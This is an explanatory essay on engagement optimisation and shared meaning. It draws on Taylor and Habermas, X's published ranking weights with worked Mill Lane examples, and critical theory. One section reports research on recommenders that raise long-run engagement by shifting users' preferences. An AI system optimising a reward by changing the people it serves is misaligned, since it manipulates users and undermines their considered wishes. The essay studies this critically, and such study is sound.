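# Engagement optimisation and shared meaning in recommender systems and AI assistants

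## What shared meaning is and why public debate needs it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, as in the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It relies heavily on engagement, which means the reactions a platform can log, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational language model. Its developer trains it first on a very large body of text, from which it learns to write, and then on people's judgements of its answers. Feeds bring people news of public affairs, and assistants explain those affairs to anyone who asks, so citizens now learn about the matters they have to settle together partly through these systems.

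Critics often say that recommender systems and AI assistants erode something citizens share, but this claim is hard to assess without specifying what that something is. It can hardly be agreement, since people who agreed about everything would have nothing to debate. Philosophers were working on this question decades before online feeds existed. Most of the vocabulary comes from two of them, the Canadian Charles Taylor and the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026.

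An invented example helps distinguish their terms. A town has two primary schools but too few children to fill both. The council proposes closing the older one, on Mill Lane, and sending its pupils to the other, two miles away.

### What makes a vote a vote

*Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (Taylor, 1971) argues against the political science of its day. As Taylor describes them, political scientists recognised only two kinds of fact: behaviour that nobody could dispute, such as a cross on a ballot paper, and individuals' beliefs and attitudes, which a questionnaire could record. They therefore treated a society's political culture as a pattern of private opinions, and what people had in common as the overlap between those opinions. On this view, if eight in ten residents think Mill Lane should stay open, that is the town's consensus, and there is nothing more to say about what they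 share.

Taylor thought that this left out what lets people hold opinions about politics. When the seven members of the town council raise their hands over Mill Lane, the hands count as a vote only because everyone present understands that each member is making a separate choice, that a rule such as a simple majority turns the choices into one decision, and that a real choice differs from a forced or faked one. Without those distinctions, he argued, people could raise hands and count slips of paper, but they would not be voting.

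Taylor developed the example of negotiation further. To negotiate, people have to see themselves as distinct parties who enter into dealings by choice and owe each other good faith. The language of bargaining reflects this, with terms for making a new offer, breaking off talks and bargaining in bad faith. Taylor contrasted this with the traditional Japanese village, where, according to the historical account he relied on, social life rested on unanimous decision. Villagers discussed and adjusted their differences, but two declared camps, each pushing for the best terms it could get, would have destroyed the consensus. Taylor thought the villagers lacked our practice of bargaining as well as our word for it. In his view, the heavens are the same whether or not people have heard of Newtonian mechanics, but bargaining is not the same practice without its vocabulary. He compared this to a rule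 of chess, an example he took from the philosopher John Searle. If the rule for the queen's move is suspended, two people can still push pieces around a board, but they are no longer playing chess.

Taylor calls understandings of this kind intersubjective meanings. They make up a practice, and no single person could own them. Residents bring their own views about Mill Lane to the council chamber, but the town must already have the idea of a council vote before anyone can try to win one. Taylor noted that a child at a missionary school may absorb the norms of a distant society but holds them only as abstract ideals, because nothing in the life around the child depends on them.

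Shared meaning is compatible with furious conflict, and Taylor held that some conflicts even depend on it. He named the Reformation, the American Civil War and the splits in left-wing parties, disputes that became so intense because both sides fully understood each other.

### Agreeing alone, quarrelling together

Intersubjective meanings give people a language for public life, and what Taylor called common meanings give them things in that life to care about together. Taylor distinguished common meanings from convergence, in which each person holds the same attitude separately. In his example of convergence, almost everyone in a society might be susceptible to a certain kind of feminine beauty without anyone knowing it except the market researchers who play on it in advertisements. The survival of a French-speaking national identity, by contrast, was a common meaning for the people of Quebec.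 They shared the aspiration and knew that they shared it, and it served as a reference point for debate and public life throughout their society.

A small example makes it easier to see how something that each person knows becomes something they share. Taylor later imagined two strangers travelling through a hot country, a scene that Laitinen discusses in *Entre Nous* (2021). Each knows that it is stifling and can see that the other knows. One turns and says, "Whew, it's hot." The remark carries no information, but it makes the heat something the two now face together and can go on talking about. Taylor regarded parliaments and the media as public spaces of a related kind, on the scale of a whole society.

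"Shared meaning" is a convenient term for both intersubjective and common meanings. It is not the same as agreement of opinion, and the two can differ greatly, as the example of the town shows.

Suppose that eight in ten residents oppose the school's closure. A father dreads the longer drive, and his feed is full of posts about it from a parents' group. A woman who lives opposite the school fears that a developer will build on the playing field, and has seen only posts about planning. A retired teacher hears from former colleagues about redundancies. None of the three knows that the others object, or why. The council could discover their agreement with a survey, and analysts at the platform could discover it from the posts that residents linger over. The analysts, like Taylor's market researchers, would then know something about the town that its residents did not. When the council offers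 a free bus, the father drops his objection. The other two never knew they were part of a majority, so they don't know that it has shrunk.

Now suppose the town splits down the middle and old friends stop speaking. Everybody there grew up with the idea that Mill Lane gives every child the same start, whether they live in a big house or a rented flat. One camp wants to keep the school because children from both ends of the town have always met there. The other wants to merge the schools because a half-empty one can no longer pay for the teachers it needs to give every child that start. Each camp accuses the other of betraying the same idea, and each understands the accusation. Taylor's own example was the American idea of freedom, a common meaning that different groups expressed differently and therefore fought over even harder. A pollster would report that the divided town has less in common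 than the town where eight in ten agreed, but on Taylor's account it has more.

Bitter disagreement does not prove that a common meaning is still strong, though. Taylor also thought that deep dissension can weaken common meanings, after which groups grow apart, develop different languages for social reality and share fewer intersubjective meanings. A quarrel might therefore be a sign that a common meaning persists or a cause of its decline, and his discussion gives no test for telling which. One plausible sign that it persists is that each side can still state the other's case in words the other would accept. In his view, a questionnaire will not settle the matter, because someone with a different reading can challenge any account of what a practice means to the people in it. This makes shared meaning hard to study empirically, and researchers have to rely on proxies such as whether two people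 saw the same stories.

### Giving reasons and getting one's way

A matter in common gives people something to argue about, and Habermas asked what they are doing when they argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains his term "communicative action" as people coordinating what they do by reaching an understanding with one another. In strategic action, each person pursues their own goal by trying to influence the others, often also through language.

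The difference lies in what a speaker commits to by speaking. Suppose a council's head of finance says at a public meeting, "We ought to close Mill Lane School, because a new roof would cost more than we spend on the library in ten years." On Habermas's account, she makes three validity claims, each of which a listener may accept or contest. The first is truth, that the roof really would cost that much. The second is rightness, that it is proper for a council to weigh a school against a budget like this and proper for her to propose it. The third is sincerity, that she means what she says and has no hidden motive, such as clearing the site for a relative who builds houses. By speaking, she implicitly guarantees that she could give reasons for any of these claims if someone contested it. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas (1984) described argument as a "court of appeal" for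 disagreements that everyday routines can no longer deal with and that people do not want to settle by force.

She could also use the same sentence strategically. She might have tested six versions on small groups of voters and kept the one that made the fewest want to protest. Her audience would still hear claims and assume she had reasons for them, and the sentence would work because of that assumption. Habermas concluded that strategic talk is parasitic on communicative talk, which he took to be the basic form.

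Most commentators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, think that Habermas's argument for the priority of communicative action fails, partly because he ties his technical terms to the two kinds of action and so presupposes what he sets out to explain. Many critics also reject his assumption that strategic actors are selfish and cannot cooperate stably. A residents' association, for example, can campaign shrewdly for other people's children. His list of three claims is also open to doubt, since a listener may reject a remark for its volume or style. The philosopher Joseph Heath suspects that only the claim to truth belongs to the meaning of what someone says. Heath still defends the distinction between communicative and strategic action, with his own arguments, and that distinction is what matters for the town.

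In *Reason and Communication*, Fuchs objects that Habermas's idea of communication is too friendly. If someone sends an anonymous death threat over the internet and the target posts back that the police have it, each has conveyed a meaning to the other, so Fuchs would call the exchange an instrumental form of communication. He is probably right about the word. But whatever the exchange is called, it still matters to the people of Mill Lane whether the head of finance will answer a question about the roof or has only calculated the effect of mentioning it.

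Communicative action does not have to end in agreement either. Habermas later distinguished a weak form, in which speakers aim to understand one another, from a strong form, in which they aim to agree. When a town closes a school by four votes to three, its residents may have understood one another very well without agreeing.

### How talk uses the lifeworld and renews it

Nobody at the meeting explains what a school is, why six-year-olds should not cross the bypass alone, or why people should let a speaker finish. Habermas called this background the lifeworld, the stock of knowledge already familiar to everyone that lets people understand one another. People rely on it without being able to examine all of it.

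In a passage from his last major work, which Fuchs quotes at length, Habermas divided the lifeworld into three components. Culture is the knowledge that a society stores and shares, society is the set of binding relations among its members, and the person is the competence that each member embodies. He described their reproduction as a circular process in which speakers draw on all three as a resource and renew them by interpreting new situations and learning from them. Mill Lane illustrates both parts of this process. Anyone can use the phrase "the same start", and its meaning expands when a mother applies it to her son, who uses a wheelchair and cannot reach the upper classrooms. A newcomer who watches the exchange learns how this town argues. Two neighbours who shouted at each other find out whether they can still run the summer fair together.

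If people renew shared meaning by talking, whatever replaces talk puts that renewal at risk. This is why Habermas, in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, worried about money and power replacing language as the means of coordinating people.

### Why not just count heads?

The town council could avoid the argument by polling the residents and doing what most of them want, or by hiring a consultant to find the arrangement with the best test results for the money. In essays of the 1960s and early 1970s, Habermas attacked the general form of both shortcuts, which he called decisionism and technocracy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains both terms. Decisionism holds that politics is a clash of subjective values that nobody can reason about, so leaders must either pick among them or add them up. Technocracy takes the goals (growth, stability,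 security) as given by necessity and leaves experts to find the best way to reach them.

He objected that both make debate unnecessary by fixing what people want before anyone has spoken. A poll taken in the first version of the town would record the father's wish for a short drive, although he has never heard about the playing field and might care about it more. The consultant's brief would fix test results as the purpose of a school, even though the residents disagree about what a school is for. Debate can change what people want, and sometimes shows them that they had misunderstood their own values. But public debate can do this only among people who share meaning, in that they are considering the same matter, take the main terms in roughly the same sense, and treat an objection as something that calls for a reply.

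Shared meaning does not require a single forum. In his early work, Habermas traced the public sphere, the arena in which private individuals discuss matters of general concern, to the coffee houses, salons and journals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Almost everyone who took part was an educated man with property, and critics said Habermas paid too little attention to the exclusion of workers and women. He later accepted, in response to the philosopher Nancy Fraser, that a society may contain many intersecting publics, as long as communication can flow between them. The parents' group and the tenants' association can therefore debate separately if their arguments reach people outside each group. It also follows that a past in which everyone supposedly joined one conversation is a poor baseline for judging the present.

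Some people are left out of every discussion. Laitinen points out that people must recognise each other as possible partners in a conversation before it can start, and that refusing this recognition is already a wrong. If nobody in the town thinks to ask the families in temporary housing about Mill Lane, those families have lost their say before anyone has given a reason.

### Three questions

The town's troubles suggest three questions to put to any feed or assistant that comes between citizens.

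The father, the woman opposite the school and the retired teacher did not come across the same issues, so their agreement did not help them.

People may not mean the same thing by the same word. Suppose the council announces a "consultation". Officials mean that they will collect comments and then decide, but residents take it as a promise to follow the majority. When the council closes the school although most comments opposed it, each side accuses the other of bad faith, though neither has lied. Unlike the camps in the quarrel over "the same start", who knew they were contesting a phrase, neither side noticed that the word had two senses until they were already in conflict.

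People can read the same material and understand it the same way without answering one another's reasons. For example, every household in a town might receive the same two campaign leaflets and agree on what they mean, but never see either campaign respond to a point the other had made.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Feeds and assistants may also affect different ones. A recommender system orders items separately for each user, so it most directly affects which issues people come across. An assistant usually talks to one person at a time, and may have more influence on the words a resident uses and on whether she takes her doubts about the roof to the head of finance or gets an answer at home and goes no further. Some of these effects will be easier to find evidence for than others. Researchers can count how many people saw a story,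 but it is harder to establish that two people understood "consultation" in the same sense. Someone has to read an exchange to judge whether a reply answered a reason or merely came after it, and another reader may dispute that judgement.

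## How engagement becomes a learned reward signal

When a resident of the town opens a feed on her phone, the platform could show her thousands of recent posts, and she will look at a few dozen. A handful are about Mill Lane School. She hasn't typed a query and no editor is choosing for her, so the platform chooses posts based on her past behaviour and that of people who behave like her.

Platforms usually predict which content will draw the most engagement from a user and place it higher, as Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, described in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). More time in the app means more time looking at advertisements. This method makes engagement a learned reward signal, a score that engineers fit to records of human behaviour and then build a system to raise.

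### From a tap to a ranking

When the woman likes a photograph of the summer fair, the platform logs who reacted, to which post and when. It also logs the posts she scrolled past, since training requires examples of people not reacting. Engineers use a vast number of these records to train a model that predicts how likely a given user is to react to a given post in each possible way. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities agree with what people did. If the model is accurate, about two in a hundred of the cases where it predicts a reply with probability 0.02 end in a reply.

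No platform can run a large model over every post each time someone opens the app. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a web page on Twitter's 2023 code release, quotes the company's engineers describing a three-stage pipeline that year. The system fetches candidate posts, ranks them with a machine-learning model, and then filters out posts such as those from blocked accounts and those the user has already seen. X, as Twitter is now called, still collects candidates before ranking them. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation for a 2026 code release, a component named Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and one named Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. Phoenix represents the user and each post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that best match the user.

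Phoenix also ranks posts, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Twitter's older system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the company's claim that it removed all of them. The transformer learns from past interactions which users tend to reply to which posts, without anyone at the company having to work out why.

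The probabilities then have to yield a single order. Let pₖ stand for the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ for the number of points the company attaches to that reaction. The score of a post for one user is

s = Σ wₖpₖ

which means multiplying each probability by its points and adding up the results. The model learns the probabilities from behaviour, but people at the company choose the points. The reward signal is therefore only partly learned. Someone decided how much a reply should count against a like.

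*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes the remaining steps. The system gathers a few thousand candidates and makes about sixty predictions for each, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. Fifty posts remain after scoring, and 35 reach the feed. After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third post keeps 43.75 per cent, so that one frequent poster doesn't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Another step holds back posts that closely resemble others already near the top.

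The system logs whatever the woman does with those 35 posts, and the loop starts again. The new records are a biased sample of her tastes, because she could react only to posts the ranking had shown her. If the system never shows her a post about the playing field, it collects no evidence that she would have cared about it. X makes some allowance for this. According to the same reading of the code, it can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, which gives the post a small audience and the model some data about it.

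### Points for a like, points for a reply

Platforms seldom publish their weights, and much of what outsiders know about Facebook's comes from leaks. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, used internal documents to describe the point system behind this change. A like earned one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned five, and a "significant" comment earned thirty. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had started giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017 and cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020.

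Twitter disclosed its engagement weights in 2023, when it published part of its code. Social Media Today's list of the main weights, taken from the company's documentation, gives 13.5 for a predicted reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author would then engage with. The personal project *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives 0.5 for a like. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* repeats a claim, based on figures from a different scoring step earlier in the pipeline, that likes got a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies only 1, which would reverse the priorities.

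The August 2026 release included the weights and was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Social Media Today relayed a list of the weights compiled by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, which agrees with the blogger's reading where the two overlap.

| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
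|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | not listed | −43 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The weights in the table partly correct for how rare some reactions are and partly reflect a judgement about what is good for the platform, so they do not show that X values one reply as much as ten likes. Twitter explained in its note on the 2023 weights that it had originally set them so that each kind of reaction would contribute about equally to the average score, and had then adjusted them from time to time to improve its business metrics. People like posts far more often than they reply to them, so without a larger weight the reply term would barely affect the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds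 the same reasoning in the 2026 code. A weight of 13.5 does not by itself show how much is due to rarity and how much to that judgement.

The weights correct for rarity and multiply predictions about a single viewer, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, contrary to a rumour that spread after the August release. People got that figure by dividing 234 by 0.5, but the formula never subtracts points for reports that other people have already made. A thousand other people could report a post without directly lowering its score in this woman's feed, although their reports might still affect it through later training or X's separate moderation systems.

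The weights also go out of date quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of a later release, a user named Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew in steps from about −43 to about −56, while the weight for a like rose to 0.708.

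Even an exact, current list of weights would leave out the more important half of the formula, the p's, which come from a trained model. Narayanan argued that the data matter much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, made a similar complaint about the 2023 release, which lacked both the data and the trained model. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity. X withheld material again in August 2026, when it did not publish the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said, plausibly, that publishing them would help spammers, but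 as a result outsiders can study how X orders posts without being able to check everything that removes posts.

### Two posts about Mill Lane

A small calculation with the 2023 weights shows what the formula does. Suppose two posts compete for the top of the woman's feed. One is a photograph of children planting a hedge outside the school. In the other, a stranger writes that the parents who want to keep Mill Lane open are only after free childcare. The model gives the hedge a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.005. For the childcare post it predicts 0.04 and 0.02. Leaving every other term aside, the scores are:

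Hedge: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175

Childcare: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29

The childcare post ranks first, with more than twice the score of the hedge post. If a thousand people similar to her saw each post, about 100 would like the hedge post and 40 would like the childcare post, but the childcare post would get 20 replies and the hedge post 5. With these probabilities, the childcare post ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 2.

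The formula doesn't account for why people reply. Of the twenty replies, one might be from a mother explaining that the school's breakfast club lets her work nights, another might correct a figure, and the rest might be insults. The system logs them all as replies, and each one trains the model to predict more replies when similar posts are shown to similar people. Twitter gave extra weight to replies that the post's author engaged with, which favoured exchanges closer to conversation, but this weight also applied when two people traded abuse.

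X's staff came to see this as a problem. In August 2026, after researchers published an audit of the platform's feed, its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to infuriate (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). He added that the company had known that angry replies brought people more of it. His admission is good evidence about the mechanism, since he had no obvious reason to invent it. He also said that a change in July had reduced ragebait enormously, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

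Bier described the change as a 15x boost to the reply prediction on friends' posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, however, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author and viewer follow each other and the post is original. The resulting weight of 20 is four times the usual weight.

With the ordinary 2026 weights, the hedge scores 0.075 and the childcare remark 0.12, so the remark still ranks higher, though by less than in 2023. If a mutual friend posted the hedge, its reply weight rises to 20 and its score to 0.15. The stranger's remark loses a quarter of its score because the woman does not follow the account, so it falls to 0.09 and the hedge ranks first. But if her friend wrote the childcare remark, it scores 0.42 and ranks above everything else in the example. The boost changes whose posts benefit from a likely reply, but it applies equally whether a friend starts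 a discussion or a fight.

Negative weights also offer some protection. If the model predicted even a 0.0002 chance that this woman would report the stranger's remark, the penalty of 234 would lower the remark's score from 0.12 to about 0.073, just below the hedge at 0.075. This protects people well against posts they find intolerable, but much less against posts that annoy them enough to answer and not enough to report. Most bad-tempered argument about a school closure is probably of the second kind.

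X has also tried to deal with posts that push people to reply. Mick describes a Grok-based check that labels such posts, and quotes X as saying that predicted replies to them do not count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was in force. If it is, X has begun to judge the posts themselves as well as count replies, but it still does not measure what the replies contain.

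### What people do and what they want

The score rests on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. The woman may tell her sister that she is sick of the arguments about Mill Lane and then spend forty minutes reading them. A system that learns from her behaviour will treat those forty minutes as evidence that she wants more.

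Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this situation mathematically. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but that it can observe only their engagement. Each user has two systems of decision-making, an idea borrowed from psychology. System 2 has considered preferences and weighs the next item against other ways to spend the time, while System 1 acts on impulse. When an item is tempting enough to trigger System 1, the user goes on to the next one, whatever System 2 would have chosen.

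A simplified version with invented numbers shows how engagement can rise while benefit falls. Suppose the woman opens the app to read a message from her sister, which is worth 10 units to System 2. Each further item reduces her benefit by 1 unit, because she would rather be doing something else. After each item, System 1 leads her to another with probability *q*, so she sees on average *q*/(1 − *q*) further items. When *q* is 0.5, she sees one extra item and gains 9 units. When the platform finds more tempting content and *q* rises to 0.9, she sees nine extra items and gains only 1 unit. At 0.95 she sees nineteen and ends up 9 units worse off than if she hadn't opened the app. System 2 can't stop her once she has started, so she deletes the app to avoid starting.

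Up to that last step, each change lengthened her visits, and an analyst watching engagement would have recorded steady improvement. The full model also produces users who spend long sessions on a platform and get little from them, and engagement that climbs until people abruptly quit. Its most useful result is that a rise in engagement can make users more or less happy, depending on how the content changed. If the sister's messages become more interesting, engagement and benefit can rise together, but if only the pull of the next item gets stronger, engagement rises while benefit falls. An analyst can't tell from the length of a visit which change occurred.

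These results come from a model and do not show how often real feeds behave this way. It is also debatable whether System 2 is the true self. Someone may be content with an idle half-hour, and people tend to claim more serious tastes in surveys than they have. But the argument assumes only that people sometimes do things they would rather not do. If so, even a benevolent platform would misread its users, so better motives would not solve the problem.

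### When a feed can gain by changing its users

So far we have assumed that the woman's tastes are fixed and that the only difficulty is inferring them, but feeds may also change them. After a month of posts about Mill Lane, she may care more about the school than she did, or she may have come to enjoy the quarrel itself. Any ranking could have this side effect, including one by date. Systems whose reward covers many visits raise a more specific worry, because they can score higher by making their users easier to engage.

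Suppose a feed can show someone either gardening posts or posts from a running feud. He reacts to gardening with probability 0.10, and that never changes. He reacts to the feud with probability 0.05 at first, but after ten visits spent on it he knows the characters and the probability rises to 0.20. A system that maximises the expected reaction on each visit will show him gardening every time. Over fifty visits, gardening yields 5 expected reactions. The feud yields 0.5 from the first ten visits and 8 from the other forty, 8.5 in all. A system that maximises the fifty-visit total will therefore choose the feud, despite getting fewer reactions early on. It needs no concept of manipulation to do so, because changing how he responds to the feud leads to a higher total.

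Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a learning system might come to exploit this possibility without its designers intending it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own future inputs, which in a feed means a change in which people visit and what they like. The researchers built simple tests in which a learner could take a larger reward at once or give up some of it to improve its later situation. A learner passed if it ignored the chance to influence its future. Some learners failed once the researchers added an outer training loop, which compared several learners over a longer period and copied the more successful ones. In a simulated recommendation task, learners with a strong outer loop improved their results partly by changing the simulated users. As a remedy,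 the researchers regularly moved each learner to a different environment so that it did not inherit the conditions it had created, and the learners then passed the tests.

Companies have an outer loop too, in which engineers test versions of a feed on randomly chosen groups of users for weeks and keep the version that brings more people back. Even if each version maximises only the next reaction, this selection could favour one that happens to change people in profitable ways. This is an inference from the simulations, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

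In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined how designers could anticipate and limit a recommender's influence on users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on simulated users' behaviour to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender before it was deployed. They then compared the predicted shifts with a benchmark of "safe" ones, such as those that would occur without the recommender, and penalised departures from it. In their simulations, recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement influenced users in ways that the benchmark ruled out. The penalty reduced this influence while still leaving a good deal of engagement.

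Choosing the benchmark is the difficult part. As Habermas argued, debate can change what people want, and few people would want a feed to hide a post about the playing field from the father in case it changed his mind. Preferences also have no obvious natural course that a researcher could use as a baseline, because neighbours, newspapers and advertising influence them too. The method can estimate how much a feed would change someone's preferences, but deciding whether the change is bad requires a separate judgement.

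Neither study observed people on a live platform, but the conditions behind the concern do exist outside simulations. *SlateQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), for example, reported live experiments on YouTube with a method designed to increase users' long-term engagement. However, a system can increase long-term engagement without changing people's tastes, by finding videos they continue to enjoy. To show that a deployed feed increased engagement by changing tastes, researchers would have to measure preferences separately from clicks, compare users the platform had randomly assigned to different rankings, and establish that the change in preferences accounted for the extra engagement.

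### How much engagement gets right

Engagement has lasted as a signal partly because it is related to what people value. Most people who watch a lecture to the end or send an article to a friend got something out of it. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis by researchers from universities, civil society and several of the companies concerned, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that search cannot replace recommendation for news, because nobody can look up an event they have not heard of. A resident who has never heard of the plan to close Mill Lane will not search for it. Behaviour also provides far more evidence than questionnaires can, without interrupting anyone. Critics who want platforms to stop maximising engagement have to say what the system should maximise instead, which Stray and colleagues treat as a serious open question.

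Platforms have found raw engagement inadequate and have added other measures to it. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow (2021) recounts that YouTube first relied on clicks, learned that a click did not mean the viewer had watched the video, and added viewing time in 2012. It later began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued". Since most viewers never see a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have answered. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's feed has a place for a survey at the twelfth position, but does not explain how the answers affect the ranking.

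*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of industry and academic experts and on public documents. It reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people using a platform, and that platforms can keep still more of them by adding indicators of quality and by asking users about particular items. This weakens the view that companies must choose between their profits and their users' considered wishes. It also fits the two-system model, in which people eventually leave a platform that serves only their impulses.

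Predicted survey answers are still predictions from behaviour, and they share some of its weaknesses. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the model will apply the first group's tastes to the second. A survey also asks one person about one item. The father might honestly give five stars to every post about the longer drive, and the woman opposite the school might do the same for every post about planning. A feed that learned from their answers would serve each of them better, but neither would find out what the other objected to. X's variety step also works within a single user's feed, so it could give each of them a pleasing mix of subjects without any overlap between the two. None of the weights that X published in August 2026 rewards a post because the user's neighbours have also seen it, or because a reply to it responded to a reason someone had given.

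## Critical theory's argument that scores displace reasons

An engagement score counts a reasoned reply and an insult alike. Some philosophers and sociologists believe this harms public debate. They draw on critical theory, a tradition that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt and whose members judge societies by their own promises of freedom. Its early members attacked cinema and radio in the 1940s, and the argument against feeds grew out of a later dispute over whether those attacks had gone too far.

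### The culture industry

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two of the institute's leading members, wrote their account of mass culture in the United States, in exile from Nazi Germany. They wanted to explain why people with good cause to protest had stopped protesting. Part of their answer was the culture industry, their name for film, radio and popular music produced as commodities. According to Habermas's summary, they thought mass media messages had replaced the conversations in which citizens once worked out their views. The industry turned art into stereotypes that repeated the world as it was, and these stereotypes kept people obedient as their consciences weakened.

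Figueiredo and Bolaño (2017), in *Social Media and Algorithms*, recall Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that the culture industry had something ready for everyone, so that nobody could escape. In the 1940s this was an exaggeration. A studio could aim a film at young men, but it couldn't pick one for each viewer. Figueiredo and Bolaño think that feeds have made the claim almost literally true, but they offer no measurements of how well platforms predict what people want. They also acknowledge that critics commonly find the original thesis one-sided, because it leaves people no power to act for themselves.

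Habermas, who belonged to the school's second generation, had made much the same complaint in 1981. He argued that Horkheimer and Adorno ignored the differences between commercial networks and public broadcasters, and ignored what audiences do. By then, researchers had found that some popular entertainment carried social criticism, and that some audiences, because of their own subculture, took a message to mean the opposite of what was intended. Broadcasters also had to satisfy competing interests, and could not abandon their journalistic duties without conflict.

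Habermas also objected in principle that Horkheimer and Adorno had set isolated minds against the economy and the state, and had overlooked the rationality in everyday talk. If a presenter announces that the parents at Mill Lane are exaggerating, a viewer can still ask whether that is true. The presenter has an advantage because she can't interrupt him, but he is still making a claim, and nobody can reliably stop people from rejecting a claim. Habermas therefore thought that mass media could strengthen social control but also help people escape it, since they bring distant matters to people who would otherwise never hear of them.

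### How money and power can replace talk

If broadcasting could not silence people, Habermas needed another explanation of what was going wrong in modern societies. He found it in steering media, an idea he adapted from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Steering media, which for Habermas were money and power, coordinate what people do without their having to persuade one another. When a council hires a roofer for a school, neither side has to convince the other that schools matter, because they only have to agree on a price. When the council orders the school's caretaker to lock the gates at six, he does so because that is his job.

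This saves a great deal of talk, which Habermas did not object to. He thought the problem begins when money or power takes over tasks that people can accomplish only by talking, such as revising their cultural traditions, holding a community together and bringing up children. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. *Habermas on colonisation of the lifeworld* (Carrigan, 2022) makes sense of social media by revisiting a passage in which he describes the demands of the economy and the state entering everyday life "like colonial masters coming into a tribal society".

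Suppose the council offered every family £500 to withdraw its objection to closing Mill Lane. The payments might well end the dispute, but the town would be no closer to deciding what "the same start" requires, and its children would have learned that objections can be sold.

Habermas presented colonisation as an assumption for social scientists to test, and he offered some support for it himself. He reasoned that if the thesis were right, people would fight over ways of life more than over wages, and compensation would not satisfy them. He thought the protest movements of the 1970s, including parents' campaigns against school reforms, fitted this pattern. The fit is suggestive, but a general change in people's values could have produced the same protests without colonisation.

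Habermas classed the mass media as generalised forms of communication, not as a steering medium. Such forms condense talk without replacing it. A reader who trusts the local paper's figure for the roof doesn't have to check it, but she could still demand the paper's reasons, and her trust depends on its having some. Anyone who applies the theory to feeds therefore has to decide whether an engagement score is more like a price or more like a reputation.

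### What Habermas made of platforms

In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) contrasts platforms with journalism. In his account, parties, lobbyists and campaigners supply claims, and journalists check them, choose among them and set out the arguments for and against. Citizens then form opposing opinions about roughly the same issues. On a platform, anyone can publish without going through this process.

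Habermas saw some good in that. He wrote that printing made everyone a potential reader and that digital networks make everyone a potential author. But it took a long time for everyone to learn to read, and people have not yet learned to be authors. He feared that, in the meantime, some of them retreat into circles whose members confirm one another's opinions and exclude anyone who disagrees.

Habermas was mainly concerned with how such people come to see public debate. Newspaper readers take the front page to be addressed to everybody, but someone who follows politics only among the like-minded may come to see the newspaper as the mouthpiece of a rival circle. Public debate, where citizens were supposed to settle competing claims, then looks to that person like one more camp. Habermas thought this more damaging than the quantity of false news, because people who no longer share any standard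 for checking a report cannot recognise a false one. He described what remained as a plebiscite of "like" and "dislike" clicks.

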